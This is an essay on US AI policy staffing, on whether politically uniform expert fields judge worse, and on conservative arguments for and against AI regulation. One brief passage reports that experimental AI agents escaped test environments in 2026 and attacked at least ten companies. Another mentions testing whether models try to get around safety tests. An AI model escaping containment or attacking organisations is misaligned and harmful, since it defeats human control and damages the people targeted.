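Pirate Wires, a technology publication with little sympathy for Biden's AI policy, looked up the later jobs of 35 of his former staff who had worked on it. Most of the senior ones had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to the AI industry.

Asad Ramzanali, who had been chief of staff at Biden's White House science office, became director of AI and technology policy at Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator, according to the Federalist Society. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, returned to Johns Hopkins University. Bruce Reed, who had come to work for Clinton three decades earlier through the Progressive Policy Institute's network, oversaw AI policy as Biden's deputy chief of staff. He then joined Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, to lead its AI work.

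Universities have employed Democratic policy experts before while their party was out of power. During Trump's first term, several future Biden officials worked at the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Biden Center, which the American Prospect, as quoted by the conservative Capital Research Center, called "another holding pen". In 2001 Baer thought that academic research had become too specialised for universities to provide policy experts with a place to work while out of government. That seems to be less of a problem in AI, where universities have set up policy centres that seek staff with government experience.

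But Baer's other worry, about corporate jobs, has partly come true. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology on Biden's National Security Council, both went to Anthropic. Joel Meyer, a former deputy assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, runs Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies, according to CSET. All three could return to government, but a Democratic president would have to consider how it would look to appoint people from a company they would then help oversee.

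### The American Innovation Policy Forum

In July 2026 former Obama and Biden officials launched the American Innovation Policy Forum to prepare Democrats for 2028. Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* reported that the forum wanted to define a centre-left view of AI and eventually a national framework for regulating it. The forum's founder, Alex Roark, worked at the Federal Communications Commission under Biden.

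The forum planned to hold listening sessions around the country and base recommendations on them. Its fellows would start briefing lawmakers on the recommendations in the autumn, advised by a council of former senior officials and other experts. If they kept to that schedule, the briefings began just as Democrats won back Congress.

This is a sensible way to find out what voters want from AI policy. Roark's example was a huge data centre in Utah, proposed the same month the governor asked residents to save water. The approach seems less suited to finding people who could run a testing programme for advanced models. The forum could help with that if its fellows turn out to be technical specialists, or if former officials on the council recommend them for jobs. Neither the size of the fellowship nor the fellows' names were public when it launched.

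Ten days after the midterms, another Democratic group, Tomorrow Together, announced a $1.1 million effort to research how to talk to voters about AI, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). Troy complained that the Center for American Progress had put messages ahead of new ideas. Democrats run some risk of doing the same with AI, and a president who wins in 2028 on a promise of guardrails will still need people who know how to write them.

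### Whether to build expertise on the losing side

Some people argue that the best time to build AI expertise in a party is just after it loses an election, because there is less competition for staff. This has some historical support. Troy found that think tanks tended to be most active when their party was out of power, partly because a friendly administration takes their best staff, as happened to AFPI in 2025.

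The argument is better advice for employers than for job seekers. A Democratic think tank could choose from many experienced people in early 2025, so a newcomer who wanted to work for Democrats faced more competition than usual.

A party's think tanks also face no less competition from AI companies after the party loses an election, because those companies will hire good people from either party at any time. OpenAI hired Ball while Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress. Think tanks on the winning side don't necessarily shrink, either. Conservative think tanks prospered under Reagan, and the Foundation for American Innovation took on nine new staff and fellows in one quarter of 2026.

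Keeping experts on salary until their party wins the presidency is also expensive. In an example with invented numbers, a donor hires 20 experts at $200,000 a year each, and 15% of those remaining leave for good at the end of each year. The party has an even chance of winning the next presidential election. If it wins, half of the remaining experts get government jobs.

| | Hired four years ahead | Hired two years ahead |
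|---|---:|---:|
| Total cost | $12.7 million | $7.4 million |
| Experts left at the end | 10.4 | 14.5 |
| Expected number who get jobs | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Cost per job | $4.9 million | $2.0 million |

Hiring straight after a defeat costs more than twice as much per official. To make up the difference, the donor would have to pay the early recruits about 58% less, and no plausible fall in competition would lower pay that far. The extra two years of experience would not make up the difference even if they guaranteed every remaining expert a job after a win, since each would still cost about $2.4 million.

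Starting early therefore makes sense only if the experts do useful work in the meantime, such as helping members of Congress write bills. It makes more sense in a subject that takes a long time to learn. Ball went from newcomer to White House adviser in little more than a year, which suggests that a donor could wait. But he is an unusual case, and earning trust within a party can take longer than learning about AI.

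The losing side is also hard to identify now, because from January Democrats will run Congress and Republicans the executive branch. Conservative think tanks will soon be able to hire committee aides who know about AI and have lost their jobs, unless the administration hires them first. Democratic think tanks may start to lose staff to Congress just as they prepare for 2028.

### What people lose while they wait

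An official who left in January 2025 will have been away for four years by the time a Democrat can offer another appointment. That gap matters more in AI than in many fields, because the models the official knew will be obsolete, and so will many of the tests for judging them. Knowledge of how to get an order through the White House or how export controls work in law lasts much longer. A reserve of officials probably needs a few people who can bring the others up to date, rather than expecting everyone to follow the technology closely.

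Think tank staff can read published research, but not the unpublished results that companies share with government testers. The easiest way to stay current is to work for an AI company, as Ball and Kelly did, but that creates the most obvious conflict of interest. Jobs at universities and think tanks carry less risk of a conflict but give less contact with the technology. Short spells in a government testing centre would help staff keep up, though an administration is unlikely to offer them to people the other party might later appoint.

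Former officials may also become attached to their old policies. Pirate Wires made the unfriendly remark that Biden's former AI officials were still arguing that they had been right all along. People who spent years on an executive order do have a reason to bring it back unchanged.

Think tanks need money to pay people who are waiting for government jobs, and one that depends on a few donors may avoid subjects that would upset them. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies about AI specialists whom outside organisations had lent to the Biden administration. He feared they were shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people", according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. His worry applies at least as much to people waiting at think tanks, who may depend on the same donors for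 years before they take office and expect to need them again afterwards. Ties to companies raise a similar question. The Foundation for American Innovation, for example, helped Anthropic review how its models handle political conversations.

Party politics also influences think tanks. *How think tanks drive polarization and policy* (Grossmann, 2024) reports the political scientist E. J. Fagan's finding that partisan think tanks helped to polarise Congress and replaced some of the nonpartisan expertise it used to rely on. Anyone hoping for an appointment has a reason to keep quiet when their party is wrong. Brookings concluded that Trump's team valued loyalty above everything else when choosing staff for his second term.

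Think tanks that supply officials to a party sometimes disagree with it. The Progressive Policy Institute made it politically easier for Clinton to add work requirements to welfare, which many Democrats opposed. In 2026 two researchers at the Foundation for American Innovation called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a Republican proposal, "a Disaster". But criticising a senator's bill is easier than criticising a policy of the president, who makes the appointments.

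## Whether political uniformity makes experts worse

Experts who nearly all share the same politics could serve the public badly in three ways. Their judgment could be worse, because they make the same mistakes and nobody corrects them. They could neglect questions that people with other politics would ask. And people on the other side could stop believing them, even when they are right. Evidence for one of these harms is not evidence for the others, since a uniform group can be accurate and still distrusted.

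Most of the research is about psychologists, social scientists, Wikipedia editors and members of the public. Nobody seems to have tested people who work on AI risk, so applying the findings to them is an extrapolation.

### When errors cancel out

The mathematical argument for mixed groups is the diversity prediction theorem, which Scott Page of the University of Michigan summarises as "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity". More exactly, the squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average of its members' squared errors minus the variance of their estimates, which is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) credits the same identity to Krogh and Vedelsby, who used it in 1995 to explain why combining several machine learning models tends to work better than using a single one.

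If the truth is *t* and the estimates *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub> have the average *c*, the theorem is

(*c* − *t*)² = average of (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *t*)² − average of (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *c*)².

The proof starts from the fact that each person's error, *x*<sub>i</sub> − *t*, is the sum of (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *c*) and (*c* − *t*). Squaring that sum and averaging over the group gives the variance plus the group's squared error plus a cross term. The cross term is zero because differences from an average add up to zero.

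Suppose the true answer is 10 and three forecasters all say 14. Each has a squared error of 16, the variance of their forecasts is zero, and the squared error of their average forecast is also 16. If someone who says 5 replaces one of them, the average squared error rises to (16 + 16 + 25) ÷ 3 = 19, because 5 is further from the truth than 14. But the average forecast is now 11 and the variance is (9 + 9 + 36) ÷ 3 = 18, so the squared error of the average forecast falls to 19 − 18 = 1.

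The table shows what happens with other newcomers, when the first two forecasters still say 14.

| Third forecast | Average forecast | Average squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 5 | 11 | 19 | 18 | 1 |
| 11 | 13 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| 20 | 16 | 44 | 8 | 36 |

The person who says 11 is the best forecaster in the table, but helps the group less than the person who says 5, whose error happens to be in the opposite direction. The person who says 20 adds variety but makes the group's forecast much worse. The theorem is always true, but it doesn't determine whom to hire, because a new member changes the average error as well as the variance.

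Political balance improves a group's average estimate only if people's politics lead them to make different errors on the question at hand. If two progressives both estimate 14 and a conservative joins them with the same estimate, the group's average is as wrong as before.

Page also gives a formula for a group's expected squared error, B² + Var/n + Cov × (n − 1)/n, where B is the members' average bias, Var is the variance of an individual's estimate, Cov measures how far their errors move together, and n is the number of people. If there is no bias and Var is 16, twenty people whose errors are unrelated have an expected squared error of 16/20 = 0.8. If Cov is 8, the error rises to 8.4, and increasing the group to 100 people only reduces it to about 8.1. A field that recruits many more people through the same few channels may therefore gain very little accuracy.

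Page and the economist Lu Hong also made the more famous claim that a random group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best ones. This depends on strong assumptions, including that whenever the group is stuck on an imperfect answer, someone in it can find a better one. Real committees get stuck, so the argument for political balance is stronger without this claim.

### Politically mixed and politically uniform groups

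The best-known evidence that political mixing helps comes from Wikipedia. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied more than 230,000 English-language articles on politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor's politics from −1 to +1, inferring it from how much text the editor had added to articles about American conservatism and American liberalism. They measured how politically mixed an article's editors were by the variance of those scores, and used a machine learning model to assign each article one of six quality grades.

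Articles with more politically mixed editors had higher quality grades, after adjusting for length, number of edits, number of editors and the editors' experience. A one-unit rise in the variance of the editors' political leanings multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for political articles and by about 2 for articles on social issues or science.

The figure of 19 is large because it describes a one-unit rise in variance, which is the whole distance from complete uniformity to an even split between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. A rise of that size would increase the odds of a higher grade by about 12% for political articles and 3% for science articles.

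Shi and colleagues also looked at the pages where editors argue about an article. Mixed teams argued at greater length but less abusively. They covered fewer topics in more varied language, and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, such as the one requiring a neutral point of view. Disagreement may have helped partly because editors had rules for settling it.

The measure of politics is rough, because someone who writes a lot about conservatism may be a critic of it. The researchers checked their scores against a survey, but only 28 usable replies came from Americans with a party preference, and the correlation was 0.35. The editors had also chosen what to work on. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people who put up with opponents may be unusual, and that teams assembled at random might not do as well.

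*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a qualitative comparison of Wikipedias in the Serbo-Croatian languages, offers some support from another setting. It treats political divisions among the Serbian Wikipedia's editors as a strength, but it covers only a few communities and cannot separate the effect of politics from their other differences.

An experiment on Americans suggests the opposite. For a study published in 2019, Becker, Porter and Centola recruited 1,120 people, half Democrats and half Republicans, and put them in single-party groups of 35. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (Chuang and Rogers, 2023) describes the design. Participants answered factual questions on political topics, such as how much the number of unauthorised immigrants had changed, and answered each question three times. In 12 groups from each party, members saw the average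 answer of four others between rounds. Each party also had four control groups, whose members could not learn from each other. The researchers paid participants according to their accuracy.

Individual answers became 35% more accurate after people saw what others in their party thought, according to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019). Democrats and Republicans also moved closer together, although neither party had seen the other's answers. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the most partisan people were also the most stubborn, since they would then pull the rest of their group away from the truth.

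An earlier experiment by Becker and colleagues, on non-political questions such as the number of sweets in a jar, suggests why. People with worse estimates tended to revise them more, which pulled the group towards the truth. Members of one party don't all make the same error, so they can still learn from each other.

This is good evidence that political uniformity need not stop a group from correcting itself. It doesn't show that uniform groups do as well as mixed ones, because the experiment had no mixed groups. The conditions also favoured self-correction, since participants earned money for being right, saw only a number, and had no reputation or job to protect. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that influence can help or harm, depending on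 whether a few people dominate the network and on how the first guesses are spread.

Politically mixed groups can also fail to use their advantage. In the experiments in *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019), people believed that others who shared their politics were better at a task unrelated to politics. They were more influenced by these people and turned to them for help even when others were more accurate. A lone conservative at an AI safety organisation could therefore fail to persuade colleagues despite being the best informed.

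### Researchers' politics and their findings

The main academic argument for political diversity is about social psychology. *Political diversity will improve social psychological science* (Duarte, Crawford and colleagues, 2015) argued that the field had lost nearly all its political diversity in 50 years. It also argued that this loss could damage the field's research, that more diversity would improve it, and that self-selection, a hostile climate and discrimination all helped explain the shortage of conservatives. The paper is a review and did not test whether politically mixed teams do better research.

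The paper describes an imbalance similar to the one among effective altruists. In a survey by Inbar and Lammers, which *Diversity of the Mind* quotes from the paper, 85% of social psychologists called themselves liberal, 9% moderate and 6% conservative.

"Political Diversity Will Improve Social Psychological Science" gives an example of how a researcher's values can become part of a measurement. A study of people who deny "environmental realities" counted respondents as deniers if they disagreed that the world was heading for a major ecological catastrophe. But someone could doubt that forecast without denying any established fact. A survey on AI could make the same mistake by treating doubt about human extinction as ignorance of the technology.

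Most of the 33 published commentaries on the paper were supportive, according to its authors' summary on the site of Heterodox Academy, a group that promotes diversity of opinion in universities. The commentators mainly stressed how hard the field would be to change.

Experiments on peer review offer more direct evidence of bias. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two. In one, psychologists reviewed a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. Some read a version in which the activists had better wellbeing than other students, and the rest read one with the opposite result. Left-leaning reviewers rated the paper more highly when the activists had better wellbeing. In the other, Norwegian researchers rated the same design for an invented study as better when the study's conclusion suited the left. Conservatives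 would probably show the opposite bias. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* (2026) cites research in which people on both the left and the right interpreted the same scientific data differently depending on their politics.

A similar problem can arise without politics. In *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) set a programming task for people applying for research jobs at an international economic organisation. A simple coding mistake gave some applicants, chosen at random, a surprising result and gave the others the result they expected. Those with the surprising result were about 20% more likely to catch the mistake. If everyone on a team expects the same answer, errors that produce it will tend to go unnoticed. Hiring someone who expects a different answer would help, whatever that person's party.

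These biases could still be too small to matter for published results. *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?* (Reinero, Wills and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 194 psychology articles that other researchers had tried to replicate, in studies with a total of more than 1.3 million participants. Doctoral students and members of the public from across the political spectrum rated how liberal or conservative each finding was. Findings with a political slant were no less likely to replicate than others.

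The project deserves some extra trust because it was an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a test together. Jarret Crawford, one of its authors, had also co-written the 2015 paper. Two of his co-authors on the project, Reinero and Van Bavel, drew on it in *Researchers' Politics Don't Undermine Their Scientific Results* to advise psychologists to worry much more about research practices and rewards than about researchers' politics.

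But replication is a limited test. The study of environmental denial could give the same result every time and still be mislabelled. Replication rates also can't show which studies were never run. The sample covered only findings that somebody had chosen to replicate, as the researchers acknowledge in PsyPost's *Political slant of psychological research does not appear to affect study replicability*.

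### The dispute over immigration research

Borjas and Breznau looked for political bias in how researchers analyse data. They used an earlier project in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, which ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

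After adjusting for academic discipline, experience and team size, Borjas and Breznau found that teams in favour of immigration reported more positive effects than teams against it. The gap was equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the estimates. Five decisions about method, including which countries to cover and whether to measure the number of immigrants or the yearly flow, accounted for about two thirds of the gap. Each decision was defensible by itself. Other participants, who reviewed each team's methods without seeing its results, gave the politically moderate teams the highest marks.

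The finding is fragile, though it got a good deal of attention. Without the adjustments, the average estimates were close, at 0.014 for the pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for the anti-immigration teams. The adjusted gap is about two and a half times as large. Only nine of the 71 teams were anti-immigration.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers and showed how much they depended on how the original authors sorted teams into disciplines. The sorting left four teams with no one to compare them to, which effectively removed 80 estimates that contradicted the theory. When Auspurg and Brüderl restored those estimates, the effect was no longer statistically significant. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports that they tried 84 versions of the analysis and that the effect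 was significant in only three, all of which kept the original authors' main choices.

In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau denied any coding error and stood by their conclusions. They had already described their evidence as exploratory. Still, a result that disappears when four teams are added back to the sample is weak evidence. It is also unclear which answer a supporter of immigration would want. A reader of the article about the reanalysis pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will reduce support for the welfare state.

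The study's authors wrote in City Journal that half of the researchers wanted looser immigration laws and fewer than one in ten wanted stricter ones. They warned that a scientific consensus can itself be biased. If political views did affect results, combining all 71 teams' results would not have cancelled the bias, because too few people would have erred in the other direction. This bias is B in Page's formula, and it stays the same however many people join.

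### Questions that nobody asks

Duarte and colleagues gave an example of how a politically uniform field can miss a question for decades. Psychologists had mostly measured prejudice against groups that conservatives tend to dislike, and concluded that conservatives were more prejudiced than liberals. Those results were not wrong, but they were incomplete. When researchers also asked about groups on the right, they found that liberals, too, disliked people whose values differed from their own.

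A few dissenters can do much more to keep a group from missing an objection than to correct a biased average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a particular objection to an AI law would occur to 30% of conservatives and 3% of everyone else. In a team of 20 with no conservatives, the chance that at least one person thinks of it is 1 − 0.97<sup>20</sup>, or about 46%. With one conservative on the team it is 61%, with two it is 72%, and with five it is 89%. The first one or two make the most difference. By contrast, if the true value is 10 and all 20 people forecast 14, the squared error of their average is 16. Changing one of those forecasts to 5 reduces it only to 12.6.

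The AI safety field seems to have missed, or been slow to answer, at least one question of this kind. Jordan Schachtel asked who would decide which AI outputs count as harmful. Someone who had spent years complaining about social media moderation would have raised this early, and a bill's drafters could have responded by defining harm narrowly. The Foundation for American Innovation's course likewise covers family life as well as national security, which few courses on catastrophic risk would do.

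But people on the left also accuse the field of neglecting questions. Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian thought it had drawn Congress's attention away from bias and privacy, which matter more to Democrats than to Republicans. A group can lean heavily left and still ignore much of what the left cares about, because its members share a theory about which dangers matter most, and adding conservatives would not have fixed that omission.

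People may also think of a question and decide not to ask it. *Science under Threat?* (2026), a study of economists, notes that there is little evidence of political influence on the content of academic research, but that experiences of censorship seem fairly common among academics. Someone who expects hostility from colleagues, or from an administration that attacks effective altruism by name, has a reason to pick a safer subject. Hiring that person does little good unless they can also disagree safely.

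### What political endorsements do to trust

*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) provides the clearest evidence on trust, from a randomised survey experiment with 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read that the scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The rest read about the journal's new visual design.

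Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less. Their belief that it was well informed fell by 0.85 standard deviations, and their belief that it was impartial by 0.63. When Zhang offered articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants, 23% of them asked for the one from *Nature*, compared with 37% of Trump supporters who hadn't read about the endorsement. Biden supporters trusted the journal only slightly more, and the endorsement did little to change anyone's opinion of either candidate.

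*Nature*'s endorsement also reduced Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. This drop was far smaller than the drop in their trust in *Nature*, but it affected scientists who had not endorsed anybody. The endorsement had no clear effect on beliefs about climate change.

Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had happened. An organisation with a reputation for neutrality therefore stands to lose the most trust. In AI policy, the risk is greater for bodies whose test results both parties need to accept than for campaign groups that everyone already regards as partisan.

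Zhang tested an open endorsement and measured its effect within minutes. The experiment doesn't show whether people distrust scientists merely because most of them vote for Democrats, or how long the effect lasts. Whether experts support a candidate or a policy also seems to matter. Zhang cites an experiment by Kotcher and colleagues in which climate scientists who argued for policies lost little or no credibility.

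If the same is true of AI, researchers can argue for licensing or mandatory testing without losing much credibility, but should be wary of endorsing the politicians who support them. That casts doubt on an exception in *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, which would perhaps let nonpartisan safety organisations endorse candidates for their positions on AI. Republican voters who saw the endorsements might notice only that the candidates were Democrats.

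Political uniformity can also reduce trust when opponents point it out. Rasley attacked METR over its staff's supposed views on borders and said little about whether its tests were any good. Experiments by Marks and colleagues suggest that such attacks can work, since people judged others' skill at an unrelated task by their politics.

A more balanced staff still might not restore trust, because conservatives may object to the subject itself. *A four-level model of political polarization over science* (2025) describes earlier research in which conservatives had less trust than liberals in "impact science", which studies the harm that industry does to health and the environment, while liberals had less trust in "production science", which develops new products. Research on the dangers of AI looks like impact science, and building AI is closer to production science. A conservative researcher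 who warned about AI might therefore face some of the same suspicion as a progressive one.

Trust in experts is also not always a sign that they deserve it. *Political polarization of trust in science* (2026) argues that liberals have come to trust science more as conservatives have come to trust it less, and that neither group is responding to how reliable science is. If that is right, Democrats may also accept a left-leaning field's claims about AI too easily, and so do little to expose its mistakes.

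### How far the findings apply to AI risk

Much of this research is about differences of opinion in general, not political differences. The theorem applies to any set of estimates, and Ferman and Finamor's experiment is about what people expected to find. The studies of Wikipedia, single-party groups and endorsements are about politics, but mostly cover subjects on which American parties already disagree.

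Some disputed questions about AI are technical. Researchers can investigate by experiment whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus or will try to get around a safety test. Political balance probably adds little to this work, and a team would gain more from adding an experienced virologist than from adding a Republican. This is consistent with the Wikipedia results, in which mixed politics was associated with much larger gains on political articles than on scientific ones.

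Other questions depend on beliefs about government and business, such as whether companies would obey a licensing law, whether officials would abuse it, and whether China would slow down if America did. People on the left and right tend to start from different assumptions about these questions, so their errors are more likely to differ. Political balance should be most useful here, and policy staff, unlike technical researchers, spend most of their time on such questions.

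Polls so far suggest that party makes little difference to how dangerous people think AI is. If the field overestimates the danger, adding Republicans who are just as worried would not correct the error. Sceptics from either party would be a better check, as would people who learned about AI outside effective altruism. A conservative who entered the field through the same websites, courses and donors as everyone else could improve its party balance and still share most of its errors.

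The reassuring experiment with single-party groups is also a poor guide to AI policy work in Washington. Its participants found it easy to change their minds, and the researchers knew the right answers and paid participants for giving them. Forecasts about advanced AI may take years to check, and if a predicted catastrophe never happens, the warning may have been mistaken or may have helped prevent it. Policy staff also depend on colleagues and funders who have opinions about AI, so they have less reason than the participants did to correct a bad estimate or voice a good one.

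Technical evidence may slightly reduce the influence of politics. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026) examined which documents American think tanks cite. Both left-leaning and right-leaning think tanks were less likely to cite their own side when the documents drew on scientific research. For right-leaning think tanks, this held in all 16 policy areas. The study doesn't show that science caused the difference, because more open-minded authors may use more of it. But it gives some hope that conservative and progressive AI experts who train separately will still read each other's work if it contains test results.

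Organisations can get some of the benefits of disagreement before they change whom they employ. They can collect forecasts privately before a meeting, so that junior staff don't copy senior ones. They can ask someone who expects the opposite result to check the code behind an important finding. On a contested question, such as how much a model helps an untrained person make a weapon, they could set up an adversarial collaboration with a critic and agree in advance which results would change each side's mind. A sceptic from a conservative think tank would be a good choice, because Republicans would then have more reason to believe the result.

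## Conservative arguments about AI risk and whether they persuade

Conservatives who want safeguards on AI usually start from concerns about China, the family, workers or the rights of states, rather than from the AI safety field's concern that a system could escape human control. They often end up supporting tests or limits on AI companies. Other conservatives share most of those commitments but conclude that the government should not interfere. Nicastro (2026), in *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, describes AI as an unusual case of an important issue on which politicians and voters are still making up their minds.

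### China and national security

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues in its November 2025 agenda that AI will determine which nations prosper, and that if China led, America could come to depend on the Chinese Communist Party for systems its economy and security need. AFPI therefore proposes a "Gold Permit" to replace all other federal permits for priority infrastructure, a worldwide ban on selling China key chip-making machines, and a highly secure data centre for the government's most sensitive work.

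Most of this would speed up AI development. The argument for winning the AI race becomes an argument for safety only when someone asks what winning would mean. *Making a conservative case for alignment* argues that an AI system outside American control would threaten the country's sovereignty as much as a Chinese system would. AFPI makes a narrower version of this argument in proposing research on systems that reliably "follow commander intent". The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against uncontrollable AI, adapted the argument in its recommendations for Trump's AI plan, proposing mandatory off-switches for "protecting the presidency from loss of control". The final plan called for research into controlling AI, but not for off-switches.

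AE Studio hoped that alignment research would make models more useful, which would let America have both safety and speed. But if a safeguard causes delay, the rivalry with China counts against it. When a reporter asked Trump in September 2026 whether he shared AI researchers' fears, he replied, "No, I don't have any" (Gil, 2026, *Trump Shrugs Off Warnings That AI Could Cause Human Extinction*). He was worried about losing to China, which he thought America led by about a year. A year's lead could also be a reason to take some care. A 30-day review before release would use up about a twelfth of it, and less if research continued during the review.

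### Inherited institutions and human control

AE Studio called the effort to stop AI from disempowering humanity conservative "in the most fundamental sense", because conservatives try to preserve the institutions and achievements they inherited. Nicastro similarly says that the Skeptics, one of three camps he identifies on the right, want to conserve an existing order and see more danger than opportunity in rapid AI development. On this view, people who want to change everything should have to show that the change is safe, especially if nobody elected them.

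The clearest attempt to turn this into policy is a letter that Humans First, which staff at the Center for AI Safety helped set up, sent to Trump on 15 May 2026. More than 60 of his allies signed it, according to Axios' *Scoop*. They asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous systems before deployment. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) quotes their complaint that "unelected elites" were experimenting on the public, and their comparison of AI to nuclear materials and aircraft, which the government already controls strictly.

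The signatories include Steve Bannon, Amy Kremer, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* also lists around three dozen church leaders.

The signatories asked for something very close to a licence, which is more than many Democrats have proposed. Their comparison with aircraft is only partly convincing, because regulators certify aircraft against standards that engineers have refined for decades, and nobody has equally good tests for advanced AI. Approval before deployment would also come too late for some dangers. For example, the experimental agents that attacked at least ten companies in 2026 had escaped from test environments.

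### Family, children and faith

Toscano, Morell and colleagues (2025) make the family argument most fully in *A Future for the Family*. They argue that technology should serve the human person, but that companies, armies and bureaucracies built today's technologies for their own purposes, with no regard for families. The market has not corrected this, so they want public policy to do it. Their ten principles include opposition to AI sexual companions, addictive software and radical life extension. Governor Spencer Cox of Utah and Kevin Roberts, the president of Heritage, signed the statement.

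Many conservatives had to overcome their own instincts to make these arguments. *Stop Hacking Humans*, published in The New Atlantis, complains that people on the right were so wary of big government that they let lobbyists make them complacent while technology began to harm the family.

AFPI's proposals are more detailed. It would require age checks for app stores and chatbots, and prohibit chatbots from discussing sex, suicide or self-harm with minors. Companies would also have to report minors' dangerous conversations to parents and the government. This reporting requirement seems hard to reconcile with Toscano and colleagues' opposition to surveillance through everyday devices.

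The religious version of the argument is about what AI will teach people to value. AFPI warns of a "post-human agenda" that rejects the inherent worth of man. Rasley, who attacked METR's staff as globalists, writes that he would be much less sceptical of AI if a model gave priority to the Ten Commandments, the Bible and America's founding documents. Like some progressives, he is asking whose values a model should follow, but his answer is very different from theirs.

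A company could meet all of these demands and still build a system that nobody could control. Supporters of the family argument must therefore go further to support testing advanced models, as Toscano did when he signed the May letter. His co-author Jon Askonas had said two months before their statement that existential risk was not a compelling reason to act in Washington.

### Workers and distrust of technology companies

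Bannon had been warning his audience about job losses for more than a year when he signed the letter. The argument is that steady work supports families and towns, while AI companies profit by replacing workers and cannot be expected to protect them. Toscano and colleagues favour technology that makes workers more skilled over technology that replaces them. They would balance the pace of automation with investment in new jobs and training, especially in industries whose workers are more likely to marry.

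Conservatives disagree about whether AI threatens jobs. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI)'s agenda compares workers being replaced by "incompetent, unreliable AI" to competition from illegal immigrants, but its remedies are training, better statistics and voluntary guidance. AFPI's *AI and the Labor Market* disputes predictions of a jobs catastrophe and argues that American workers are winning. Nicastro finds the Skeptics' proposals vague on labour, a subject that makes Republicans uncomfortable.

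In October 2026 Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" platform. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the platform combined export controls with visa restrictions. Both policies appeal to populists, but they could conflict. American AI companies rely heavily on researchers born abroad, so broad visa restrictions might reduce the American lead that export controls are supposed to protect.

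### State authority and preemption

Some Republicans defend state AI laws because they think a state should be able to protect its residents when the federal government doesn't. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed federal preemption and promoted an AI "bill of rights", which failed. The Trump administration told Republican legislators in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill, which included transparency requirements for companies. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that this annoyed some of the president's supporters.

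Humans First's *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked* applies the principle at the level of the town council. The group defends every American's right to protect their community and state, calls itself "pro-innovation", and does not support a national ban on new data centres. That position is consistent, because a national ban would also take the decision away from towns that want a data centre.

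The administration replies that companies cannot work under a "patchwork of conflicting state laws". This argument has some force, because people use the same model in every state, and one large state could end up setting the rules for the rest. Conservatives who dislike California's politics have particular reason to worry about this. But state authority is compatible with the May letter, since Congress could require federal approval of the most powerful models and still let states add protections for children. Both would conflict with a federal law that overrides state laws and puts little in their place.

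The argument for state authority is also only about who should decide. States are equally free to repeal laws that slow down energy projects, as AFPI wants them to do.

### The conservative case against regulation

AFPI's main historical warning is nuclear power, where it blames the environmental movement for destroying America's lead in the 1970s. It fears that the same reflexive opposition would give China the lead in AI. The signatories of the May letter drew the opposite lesson from nuclear power. Both could be right, since a government can strictly control dangerous material without making reactors nearly impossible to build.

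Many conservatives also make a moral argument for growth. AFPI expects AI to help cure diseases, raise crop yields and bring manufacturing jobs home, so a delay would deprive people of these benefits, even if nobody could identify who they were. In *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, Lowe Doescher (2026) accuses Democrats of following AI company leaders who want a slowdown.

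Vice President Vance suggested in Paris in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, made a similar charge against Anthropic in the week after its shares began trading, alleging that it had campaigned for years to amplify fear and rig the rules.

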